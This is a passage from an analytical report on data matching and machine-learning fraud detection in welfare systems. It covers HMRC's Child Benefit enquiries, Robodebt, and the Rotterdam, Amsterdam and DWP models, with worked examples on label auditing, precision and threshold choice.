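HMRC had planned to run the rollout with staff from its tax credits work, who had experience of such enquiries, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes some judgement, since a payment might be a pension, wages from an international employer, or a director's salary from her own company. HMRC decided this was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the family had lost its payments. Marks told the Treasury Committee that the aim was to "streamline the process".

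HMRC could have opened fewer cases, waited for the experienced staff, or made the check easier. In October 2025 it did make the check easier, training the new staff to use a simplified version, and by mid-November they had cleared 5,327 of the suspended claimants. Going by the auditors' figures from April 2026, if HMRC had used that version from the start, it would have suspended roughly 8,800 eligible claimants instead of 14,200, and precision would have been about 49% instead of 38%.

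An employment check could not have helped the rest, because PAYE does not cover people who are self-employed or living on benefits. The Detail reports that these groups make up most of the cases. The simplified check found only 38% of the claimants whom HMRC eventually accepted as eligible. An agency that stops payments first will therefore stop many wrongly, even with this check. In the pilot, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible. HMRC nevertheless took the pilot's results as support for immediate suspension, because they compared well with its other Child Benefit enquiries, where about half of claims were wrong.

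The missing check also does not explain why the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54% of matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. The auditors counted people cleared through PAYE in both totals, so the timing of the check doesn't affect the comparison. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The five-year search may also have contributed by picking up families who had gone abroad and since come home.

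### Who may change the process

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the employment check. HMRC told the auditors that the staff had felt they had the authority to make such decisions themselves. The staff had nobody obvious to ask, because HMRC had not appointed a senior responsible owner, the one official who answers for a government project from start to finish. HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change.

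The people at the workshop could have estimated the check's effect from the pilot. It removed 527 claimants, and HMRC still suspended 1,411 who were eligible. Without the check, HMRC would have suspended all 1,938, or 37% more.

They also agreed on a longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It had 73 questions over 14 pages, compared with 14 questions in the pilot, and HMRC neither tested it nor showed it to its own customer service specialists. A form is a data source too, and an eligible parent who gives up partway through will look the same to HMRC as one who has moved abroad.

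Nobody outside HMRC stopped the changes either. A cross-government board had reviewed the pilot and supported a wider rollout in 2025. But its remit covered data sharing, and HMRC regarded the employment check as an internal matter and did not mention it. The board backed the rollout based on results from a process that HMRC had already decided to change. It has since told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major changes, and it now asks departments to declare them once a year. An annual declaration would have come too late for most of the families in 2025.

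In its data protection assessment, which The Detail obtained under freedom of information law, HMRC called the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable". It expected appeals to correct mistakes and weekly meetings to expose problems quickly. But the figures it tracked most closely were the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses prevented. Its only direct measure of what happened to eligible claimants was the number who telephoned.

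HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September and opened about 21,400 more in the next six weeks. Claimants had a month to reply, so when the expansion began HMRC could have received replies to only its earliest letters. Calls equalled 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September and 13% two weeks later. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other.

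A usable approval rule could be short. Whoever proposes a change writes down who will be newly affected and reruns the pilot cases under the new process. The senior owner then approves the change in writing and sets the share of wrong suspensions at which the work will stop. She starts with a small batch and expands only when most cases in that batch have an outcome.

### Why the count of wronged families kept changing

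By early 2026 the press was reporting that HMRC had wrongly stopped payments to more than 17,000 families, as in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The figure came from Marks, who had given it to the Treasury Committee in January. HMRC corrected it two months later, and the count is now about 14,400.

| End of month | Eligible, first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, first reported | Ineligible, corrected |
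|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | – | 600 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,019 | 1,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,109 | 1,000 |
| February 2026 | – | 13,700 | – | 9,600 |
| July 2026 | – | 14,400 | – | 9,300 |

The November figure comes from a written answer by a Treasury minister, Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*. The corrected figures come from Marks's letter of September 2026.

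The early counts of eligible families were too high because of a recording error. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter from Marks, HMRC had included cases that its staff screened but never opened, so those families presumably never lost a payment. The same review raised the number of claimants in Northern Ireland from 346 to about 800.

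The early counts of ineligible claimants were roughly accurate but were taken too soon. A parent who needs the money replies quickly, whereas someone who has moved abroad may never reply, and HMRC closes that case only after the deadline. Between the end of December and the end of February, the number of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 to 9,600, while eligible claimants rose by only 900. In January the committee's chair took the figures to mean that 5% of the claims were fraudulent. Marks replied that the rate would probably settle between 30% and 50%, and it has settled at 39%.

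The National Audit Office's press summary also gives a low number, "over 8000" eligible claimants. That figure seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the late employment check cleared, although HMRC had suspended their payments too.

HMRC's statisticians checked the March figures, but the National Audit Office used management data that it did not audit. The categories are also loose, since "eligible" includes people who merely said over the telephone that they were eligible, and "ineligible" includes people who did not answer. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. If an agency trained a model on these outcomes, the model would learn the mistakes in both categories.

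### Correct records and wrong conclusions

Australia's Robodebt scheme would have failed even with better data matching, because the tax office recorded income for a whole year, while entitlement to benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Where the benefits agency lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

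Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while she is on benefits. Her income for the tax year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore produces A$1,000 of apparently unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed, or A$13,000 altogether.

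Her tax record and her reports are both correct, and both belong to her. The error comes from treating a year's income as if it had arrived evenly. Averaging works for people with steady wages, so a test on permanent full-time employees would have found nothing wrong. It fails for casual and seasonal workers, and for anyone who claims benefits for only part of the year, as people who lose their jobs tend to do. Payslips would have settled whether someone owed money, but the scheme largely left recipients to find them, sometimes years later. In 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

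South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. The social security agency checks applicants' bank accounts each month and refuses those who seem to have received more than R624. Bank records show that money arrived, but the agency needs to know whether the applicant has means to live on. A loan, a gift to pay for a funeral, or money collected for a neighbour who has no account can all look like income. The bank figures are recent and detailed, unlike Robodebt's yearly totals, so fresher data would not solve the problem.

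Campaigners challenged the rules, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government on several of them, including its broad treatment of money in an account as income. The government applied for leave to appeal, which under South African law normally suspends the court's order until the appeal is over. A ruling like this therefore does not immediately help an applicant whom the bank check has excluded.

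### The case for matching, and the relaunch

Agencies have good reasons to match data. HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to fraud and error in Child Benefit in 2024/25, about 2% of what it paid out, and unreported moves abroad are among the main causes. Without travel data, it would have to rely on parents to report that they had left, or periodically ask every family to prove its residence. HMRC argued that it was better to trouble a small group than everyone, and the 2025 enquiries reached fewer than one family in 250.

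The savings are substantial but less certain than they look. HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the 2025 rollout, compared with the £128 million it had expected for the first year. The £60 million works out at about £6,500 for each ineligible claimant, or nearly three years of payments to a family with two children, so the estimate probably depends heavily on how long HMRC thinks these people would have kept claiming. Based on the pilot, HMRC had projected a return of £14 for every £1 spent, while the Treasury usually expects at least £3. HMRC has not yet calculated the cost of the repairs. Compensation will hardly change the result, since HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people by April 2026.

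The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying such methods and manage the risks better. That seems right, because the case for matching supports asking families questions, but not stopping their money before they have had a chance to answer.

HMRC accepted this when it restarted the work in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before it suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC again checks employment first. It has added ferry and rail journeys to the data, removed claimants in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and excluded cases in which the child was born after the absence. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. It began with 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one. A director now leads the group that oversees the work.

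By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Nearly half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants. The ineligible share will rise if people who have moved abroad again take the longest to be counted. Some eligible families will still lose money because a parent never receives the letter and so cannot reply. One adviser told HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive.

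Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government had announced. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office are considering a longer search period, the same kind of change that went unnoticed in 2025. This time HMRC has told Parliament beforehand, and it promises not to open enquiries about absences that ended before the family's claim began.

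## Checking the records and labels a model learns from

A model trained on HMRC's Child Benefit outcomes would learn to pick out people who do not answer letters, because those outcomes count parents who never replied as ineligible. Before training a model, somebody has to check whether the labels are correct and which people are missing from the records.

The obvious check, comparing a record with its source document, catches only one of the four faults in the table, and it sometimes misses that one.

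| Fault | How officials introduce it | Does a clerical check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | They record a serious assault as a minor one | Yes, if the source document is true |
| Stand-in label | They record arrests because they cannot observe offending | No, the arrest did happen |
| Selective labels | They learn outcomes only for cases they chose to investigate | No, the other cases have no outcome to check |
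| Uneven enforcement | They investigate one district four times as often as another | No, every record may be correct |

### How each fault gets into the records

Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, according to *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019). A clerk could have corrected these records by checking them against the victims' statements, but such a check cannot detect a false source document. In Chicago, the US Justice Department found video and other evidence that contradicted officers' written reports. A database that copied those reports accurately would have passed any clerical check.

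Agencies often cannot observe what they want to predict, so they use something they can count. Police, for example, have records of arrests but not of every offence. Suppose they make arrests for half of all offences in one district and a fifth in another. Two arrests then suggest about four offences in the first district and ten in the second. A woman from the more heavily policed district has probably offended less than someone from the other district with the same arrest record, but police are more likely to arrest her for any new offence. A model that includes her district may predict her future arrests more accurately, but an official who reads the score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that she is the more likely of the two to offend.

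In this situation it can help to give the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when. Roughly, a variable does harm if it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one, among people who are alike in every other variable. They also tried leaving variables out of a model that predicts patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their needs. A version with 128 variables on current health found more patients with serious needs than a version that added past costs and demographic details, 150 variables in all. (The data were a synthetic copy of real records.)

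Selective labels are harder to notice because nothing in the file is wrong. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem in symbols. X is what the file contains, Y = 1 means the claim is wrong, and D = 1 means an official chose to investigate. The agency wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a claim is wrong given the file. Training on investigated cases gives it P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that a claim is wrong given the file and an official's decision to investigate. The two can differ widely if officials act on things that never reach the file, such as a caller's tone of voice. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that child-abuse hotlines have this problem, since staff see what happens only in the cases they take up. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026),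 medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. If only some patients get the definitive test, estimates of how well doctors diagnose a disease can be very inaccurate.

Uneven enforcement can mislead a model even when officials investigate at random within each district. In an invented example, two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 5% of whom have broken a rule. Officials check 400 claimants in the first district and find 20 breaches, then check 100 in the second and find five. These records are all accurate, but if the software treats the 1,500 unchecked claimants as honest, the first district appears to have four times as many rule-breakers and will get most of the next round of checks too. If the software leaves out the unchecked claimants, both districts show the correct rate of 5%.

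### Auditing a sample of labels

The audit starts with a question that any two people would interpret the same way. An auditor can answer "Did this claimant receive money in March that she was not entitled to?" from her bank statements and the benefit rules, but the answer to "Was this claim suspicious?" depends on what the auditor considers suspicious.

Staff draw records at random from the whole training set. The sample must include people labelled honest, because checking only the people labelled fraudulent would not reveal fraud that officials missed. Staff remove the label and any notes that give it away, because someone who knows that a colleague found fraud may read an ambiguous bank transfer differently. Two people who did not work on the original cases then separately establish the facts again from payslips, bank statements and letters.

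The following illustration uses 300 records. Each auditor finds fraud in 90 of them, and the two give the same answer in 270, or 90%. That sounds better than it is. Two people who each answered "fraud" at random 30% of the time would agree in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this:

(0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.76.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A third person settles the 30 disagreements. If kappa had been 0.3, the agency would have had to rewrite the question, because correcting labels is pointless when careful people cannot agree on the right answer.

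The settled answers differ from the recorded labels in 24 cases:

24 ÷ 300 = 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%.

The agency should also report how many errors are missed frauds and how many are false accusations. Suppose the settled answers include 90 frauds. If all 24 errors are missed frauds, officials labelled 66 of the 90 frauds correctly (73%) and accused no honest people. If all 24 are false accusations, officials labelled every fraud correctly but also labelled 24 of 210 honest people as fraudsters (11%). The error rate is 8% in both cases, but only the second would teach a model to flag honest people.

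Errors may also be concentrated in one group. If 60 of the 300 claimants needed an interpreter and 12 of the errors are theirs, their error rate is 20%, compared with 5% for everyone else. Because the group is small, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. The sample is large enough to establish a gap but not to measure it precisely, so the agency should sample more records from the smaller group.

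Medical researchers make similar recommendations. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that biased labels cannot be detected from the recorded data alone, because a difference between groups might be real or might come from the labelling. Closely re-examining a subset of the data can sometimes show which. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* asks whoever publishes a dataset to say who chose the labels, how they generated them, and where they relied on personal discretion or a proxy measure. A benefits agency could write a page with this information in an afternoon. The page would also help the agency meet the duty to examine training data, which the EU AI Act will impose for high-risk systems.

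An audit of training records and labels finds wrong entries, including some that rest on a false document, if the auditors check evidence from more than one source. It also shows how often a stand-in label differs from the truth, if the auditors can establish the truth. But it provides no information about people whom officials never investigated, because they are not in the training set.

### What wrong labels do to measured precision

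An agency usually tests its model against the same kind of label it used for training. The audit makes it possible to work out how much the labels distort that test.

Suppose the model flags N people and its true precision is P. Then NP of the flags are right and N(1 − P) are wrong. The labels mark a share s of the right flags as positive, and a share f of the wrong ones. The number of flags that appear correct is therefore NPs + N(1 − P)f, and dividing by N gives

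measured precision = Ps + (1 − P)f.

With P = 0.5, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, measured precision is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Half of the model's positive predictions are correct, but the test puts the share at 45%. Poor labels can also make a model look better than it is. If P is 0.2, measured precision is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. With these values of s and f, the test understates any precision above one third and overstates any below it.

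The agency can turn the formula round to recover the true figure:

P = (measured precision − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.45 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.5.

This correction works only if, among people who committed fraud and separately among people who did not, the chance of a wrong label is the same whether or not the model flags them. A model trained on the faulty labels tends to break this assumption, because it learns to flag the kind of people officials used to accuse wrongly. Suppose f is 0.1 overall but 0.3 among flagged people. Measured precision is now 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, and correcting it with the overall f gives about 0.64, which is further from the true 0.5 than the uncorrected figure. To avoid this, the agency should audit a separate sample of flagged cases and estimate s and f from that sample.

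The formula also shows how labels can hide unequal treatment. If true precision is 0.5 for two groups, but f is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other, the measured precision is 45% for the first and 55% for the second. The model seems to work better for the group that officials falsely accuse more often. DWP's similar precision for UK and non-UK nationals is therefore reassuring only if officials' refusals were equally fair to both groups.

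### Police records made under unlawful practices

Richardson and colleagues identified 13 American jurisdictions where police had developed or used crime-prediction software around the time of a government investigation or court-supervised reform over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine of these, records from the period of misconduct were available to the software, and in the other four the researchers could not tell whether they were.

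Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of committing or suffering a shooting. Most of its variables came from arrests, which need not end in a conviction. A civil liberties group had found that many of the city's police street stops were unlawful and that they fell disproportionately on Black residents. The data made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people. More than a third of them had no arrest and no record as a victim of crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. The list scored 56% of all Black men under 30 in Chicago.

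The study establishes that tainted records were available to the software. It does not measure how much they changed any prediction, and secrecy usually prevented the researchers from tracing which records a system had used. The researchers doubt that cleaning the data would work, because misconduct can affect anything an officer writes down. PredPol, a company that sold prediction software, said it left out drug offences and traffic citations to remove officers' bias. But officers also decide what to record as a crime. In New York, some commanders had gone to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, and no later check of the records could recover those complaints.

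A benefits agency has a better chance than a police force of correcting its records, because payslips and bank statements exist independently of the official who investigated the claim. A street stop may leave only the officer's account. The researchers' argument is strongest where the official's word is the only evidence.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate, about 1,000 a year on average. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the model, and through a mistake by the city it also obtained the training data, but without the labels. The model consists of 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and their combined output is a score between 0 and 1.

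The city's model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about a person's appearance. One variable was a code for the language the person spoke. A clerical check would have found that many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. People with that code were over-represented among the high scores.

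The labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud", but "yes fraud" also covered people who had broken a rule by accident. About half of the people in the training data were labelled "yes fraud", whereas Rotterdam found a breach in only about 21% of cases when it investigated recipients at random. The training data came from random checks like these, anonymous tips, investigations of particular groups, and investigations of people the model had selected. The city retrained the model every year, so the model's past selections influenced its later ones.

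The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Even if those 52 had been a random sample and half of them had broken a rule, the true rate of rule-breaking among people under 27 could plausibly have been anywhere from 37% to 63%. Age was still the most important variable in the model, and younger people got higher scores.

Lighthouse Reports tested the effect of a characteristic by using the model to score two copies of the training data that differed only in that characteristic. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when everyone was listed as having poor Dutch as when everyone was listed as having good Dutch. It flagged 1.25 times as many when everyone was listed as female as when everyone was listed as male. These tests cannot show whether the model's errors fell more heavily on women or on people with poor Dutch, because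 the city withheld the labels.

Rotterdam had code to check whether the model over-selected people by age, gender, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it never ran the check. It changed which variables the model used four times, and says that other internal assessments found bias it could not remove. An article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results.

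The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection. If random selection finds breaches in 21% of cases, the model would find them in about 32 of every 100 investigations, and the other 68 people would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined a graph of the model's performance for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the improvement is small for a system that could send investigators into people's homes.

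### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model in 2019 and tried hard to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Smart Check screened new welfare applications and marked some as "investigation-worthy", a job that caseworkers had done by hand. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and have a larger share of them find something. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used only 15 variables, such as assets and previous benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) records that a council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to cut the number of variables and drop age. Staff could also see how each variable affected a score.

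The labels were weaker than the design. The label "investigation-worthy" describes what an official ought to do next, and the city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective judgement. Lighthouse Reports, which later audited Smart Check with the city's help, found that over 50% of the training cases had this label, while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

Amsterdam tested the model for bias before using it on anyone. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly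 flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, and women more often than men.

These are four of the ways to compare the first model's results:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

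The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A model generally cannot satisfy all of these measures at once if the share of people worth investigating differs between the groups. Judging from the figures, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating. Nobody knows how much of that gap was real and how much came from the officials who set the labels.

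The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias. Suppose officials marked 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83 brings both groups to 50. Among the unmarked applicants, each Western one counts as about 0.83 cases and each non-Western one as 1.25. The model is then less likely to associate nationality, or anything correlated with it, with a need for investigation.

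This worked in tests. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. A gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct, also grew.

The city then used the model to screen nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Lighthouse dates this pilot to June to August, while the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists April to July. Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and found problems about as often as caseworkers had. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. In November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the project, which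 had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to the training data. A model trained on data where half the cases are positive will give scores that are too high for a population where few are. The city could have compensated by raising the threshold for a flag. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023. The officials who reviewed the flags may have judged differently from the experts in the earlier test, and with 1,600 applications some of the change could be chance. Comparing the model's results with those of caseworkers might have helped, but accounts conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when Lighthouse asked it to rerun them.

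### Choosing a remedy

Relabelling is the best way to correct wrong entries, and to replace stand-in labels when the true outcome is documented somewhere. It takes less work than it sounds. If two people had each spent two hours on every one of Amsterdam's 3,400 cases, the work would have taken 13,600 hours, or about eight years for one person. An agency can audit 300 records first to find out whether it needs to relabel the rest. When the true outcome can't be found, the agency can still drop variables that probably affect the recorded outcome more than the true one, but it has to defend that choice by argument because the data can't show whether it is right.

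Reweighting takes much less work because nobody reopens a file. But it only changes how much each label counts, so it doesn't correct false ones, and it can balance only the groups that somebody thought to include. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned before the pilot that a model might be fair to migrants overall but still unfair to migrant women. An agency should use reweighting only to adjust sound labels, and should test the result on new cases.

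Only random investigations deal directly with selective labels. Suppose officials investigate 500 of 10,000 claims and find 150 wrong. Without further information, the total number of wrong claims could be anything from 150 to 9,650. The agency then checks 400 of the other 9,500 at random and finds 20 wrong, or 5%. That suggests officials missed about 475 wrong claims, roughly three times as many as they found, with a plausible range of roughly 310 to 720. The agency can also use the 20 new cases to see what kinds of wrong claims officials missed.

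The drawback of a random sample is that 380 people who did nothing wrong go through a check. This would be hard to justify if the check involved home visits and suspended payments. But a check of documents, with no consequences until someone finds a problem, is a fairly small imposition, and everyone is equally likely to be chosen. Rotterdam already had such a sample. It must have been able to identify the random cases to calculate the 21%, so it could at least have tested the model on them alone.

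Statisticians have tried to avoid the need for new investigations. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that some officials are stricter than others. If similar cases reach both kinds, the strict official's findings can suggest what the lenient one missed. The paper finds the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong. The 2018 work on expert consistency instead treats officials' decisions as labels where they nearly always agree, which fails if they share a prejudice. When officials acted on facts outside the records, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results. These methods are worth using on old data, but an agency that can choose 400 claims at random to investigate needs them less.

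The last option is not to build the model. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients urged this in 2022, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. An agency should choose this option if an official's judgment is the only evidence for its labels, or if it will not investigate a random sample. It will still have to decide whom to check. Amsterdam returned that decision to its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had already measured. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

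## Testing a system's accuracy before launch and in service

A model trained on sound labels can still make too many mistakes to be worth using. The agency therefore tests it on claims not used in training, compares it with simpler ways of choosing cases, sets a threshold for flagging claims, and breaks down the results by group. The agency then runs the model for a while without acting on its output, tries it on a small scale, and keeps measuring its errors while it is in service.

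### Later claims and a fair comparison

Staff should train the model on older claims and test it on newer ones. They might train it on claims from 2023, use the first half of 2024 to choose the threshold, and keep the second half for the final test. If they split the claims at random instead, the same fraud gang or badly worded form can appear in both the training and test data, and the model will do better in the test than on next year's claims. They should leave out the latest claims, because some of their outcomes will not be settled yet.

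In this illustration, 2,000 of 100,000 claims (2%) are wrong. The system has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

- Right flags: 2,000 × 80% = 1,600
- Wrong flags: 98,000 × 5% = 4,900
- Precision: 1,600 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 25%

This system sorts 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 94.7% accurate, but a system that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

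Comparing methods that flag the same number of claims is more useful. An official who picked 6,500 claims at random would find about 130 wrong ones, so the system finds about 12 times as many. But if a one-line rule, such as flagging everyone whose rent rose twice in a year, found 1,500, the model would add only 100. The agency might then sensibly prefer the rule, because claimants and their lawyers can read it. The agency should also let caseworkers pick claims in their usual way and check how many are wrong.

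DWP compares its Advances Model with a random sample. It also records that it used to require every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance, and compared with that practice the model spares many people a journey. But in the transparency record's section on alternatives, DWP says only that it has several complementary fraud controls, which leaves open whether a simple rule would work as well as the model.

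DWP's figure of 2.9 compares the Advances Model's hit rate with that of a random sample, which DWP says combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half and half, the ratio could not exceed two (apart from chance), because the high-risk half alone would give the sample half the model's hit rate. Presumably DWP took the same fraction of each group, so that the sample resembles all requests. In that case, multiplying the ratio by the share of requests flagged gives the sensitivity. In the illustration, 12.3 × 6.5% ≈ 80%. If the Advances Model refers 5% of requests, it catches about 2.9 × 5%, or 15%, of the fraud that reviewers would recognise. DWP withholds the number of referrals, so outsiders cannot calculate the model's actual sensitivity.

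Comparing fraud before and after launch would not show how well the model works either. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gives DWP's estimates of fraud in advances as £20 million to £85 million in 2021/22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024/25. These ranges overlap, and DWP changed other controls in the same period. In Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the permanent secretary says those wider improvements prevented considerably more fraud than the model did directly.

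### When wrong claims are rare

Precision depends on how common wrong claims are, as well as on the system:

precision = (share wrong × sensitivity) ÷ (share wrong × sensitivity + share correct × (1 − specificity)).

The table applies this to the same illustrative system, again with 100,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Flags | Right flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,375 | 400 | 7% |
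| 1% | 5,750 | 800 | 14% |
| 2% | 6,500 | 1,600 | 25% |
| 5% | 8,750 | 4,000 | 46% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 80% |
| 50% | 42,500 | 40,000 | 94% |

A test set with an unrealistic share of wrong claims will therefore mislead the agency. About half of Amsterdam's training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy". This system would show 94% precision on a test set with that proportion, even though three out of four of its flags on ordinary claims would be wrong.

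The table also shows why managers should not use the number of flags to judge whether a system is working well. If the share of wrong claims falls from 2% to 0.5%, the system raises only 17% fewer flags, but precision drops from 25% to 7%. Reviewers would have almost as many flagged claims to check, and nearly all of those claims would be correct.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but lets more wrong claims through. Suppose a higher threshold gives the illustrative system 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

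| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Wrong flags | 4,900 | 1,960 |
| Wrong claims missed | 400 | 800 |
| Precision | 25% | 38% |

The lower threshold adds 3,340 flags, and only 400 of them (12%) are right, so the overall precision of 25% overstates how accurate the extra flags are. The agency wrongly flags 2,940 more people to catch 400 more wrong claims, or about 7.4 people for each wrong claim caught. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing a wrong claim does more than 7.4 times as much harm as wrongly flagging a correct one.

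Suppose a missed claim costs £1,000, net of the cost of checking it, and a wrong flag costs £100 in staff time and trouble to the claimant. The ratio is 10, so the agency should choose the lower threshold. If it suspends payments during the check, the claimant may have to borrow to pay her rent, and a wrong flag might cost £400. The ratio then falls to 2.5, and the higher threshold is better.

When the scores are well calibrated, meaning that 12% of claims scored at 0.12 really are wrong, the agency can calculate the threshold directly:

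threshold = cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a missed claim).

With these costs it is 100 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.09 without suspension and 400 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.29 with it.

DWP used to pause Universal Credit claims that its software flagged. According to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, a senior official told MPs that DWP had stopped doing this routinely after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. An agency that makes a change like this should recalculate its threshold for flagging cases, because each wrong flag now does less harm. The agency's leaders should decide how much weight to give each kind of error and publish those weights, because claimants bear some of the harm and have no say if an analyst makes the decision.

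### DWP's results by group

An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP then agreed to publish its analysis and did so in July 2025.

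The published assessment compares how often the model refers each group with how often those referrals are correct. A figure of 2 means the outcome is twice as likely for that group as for the comparison group. For age, the comparison group is people aged 35 to 44.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
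| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness, compared with those who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

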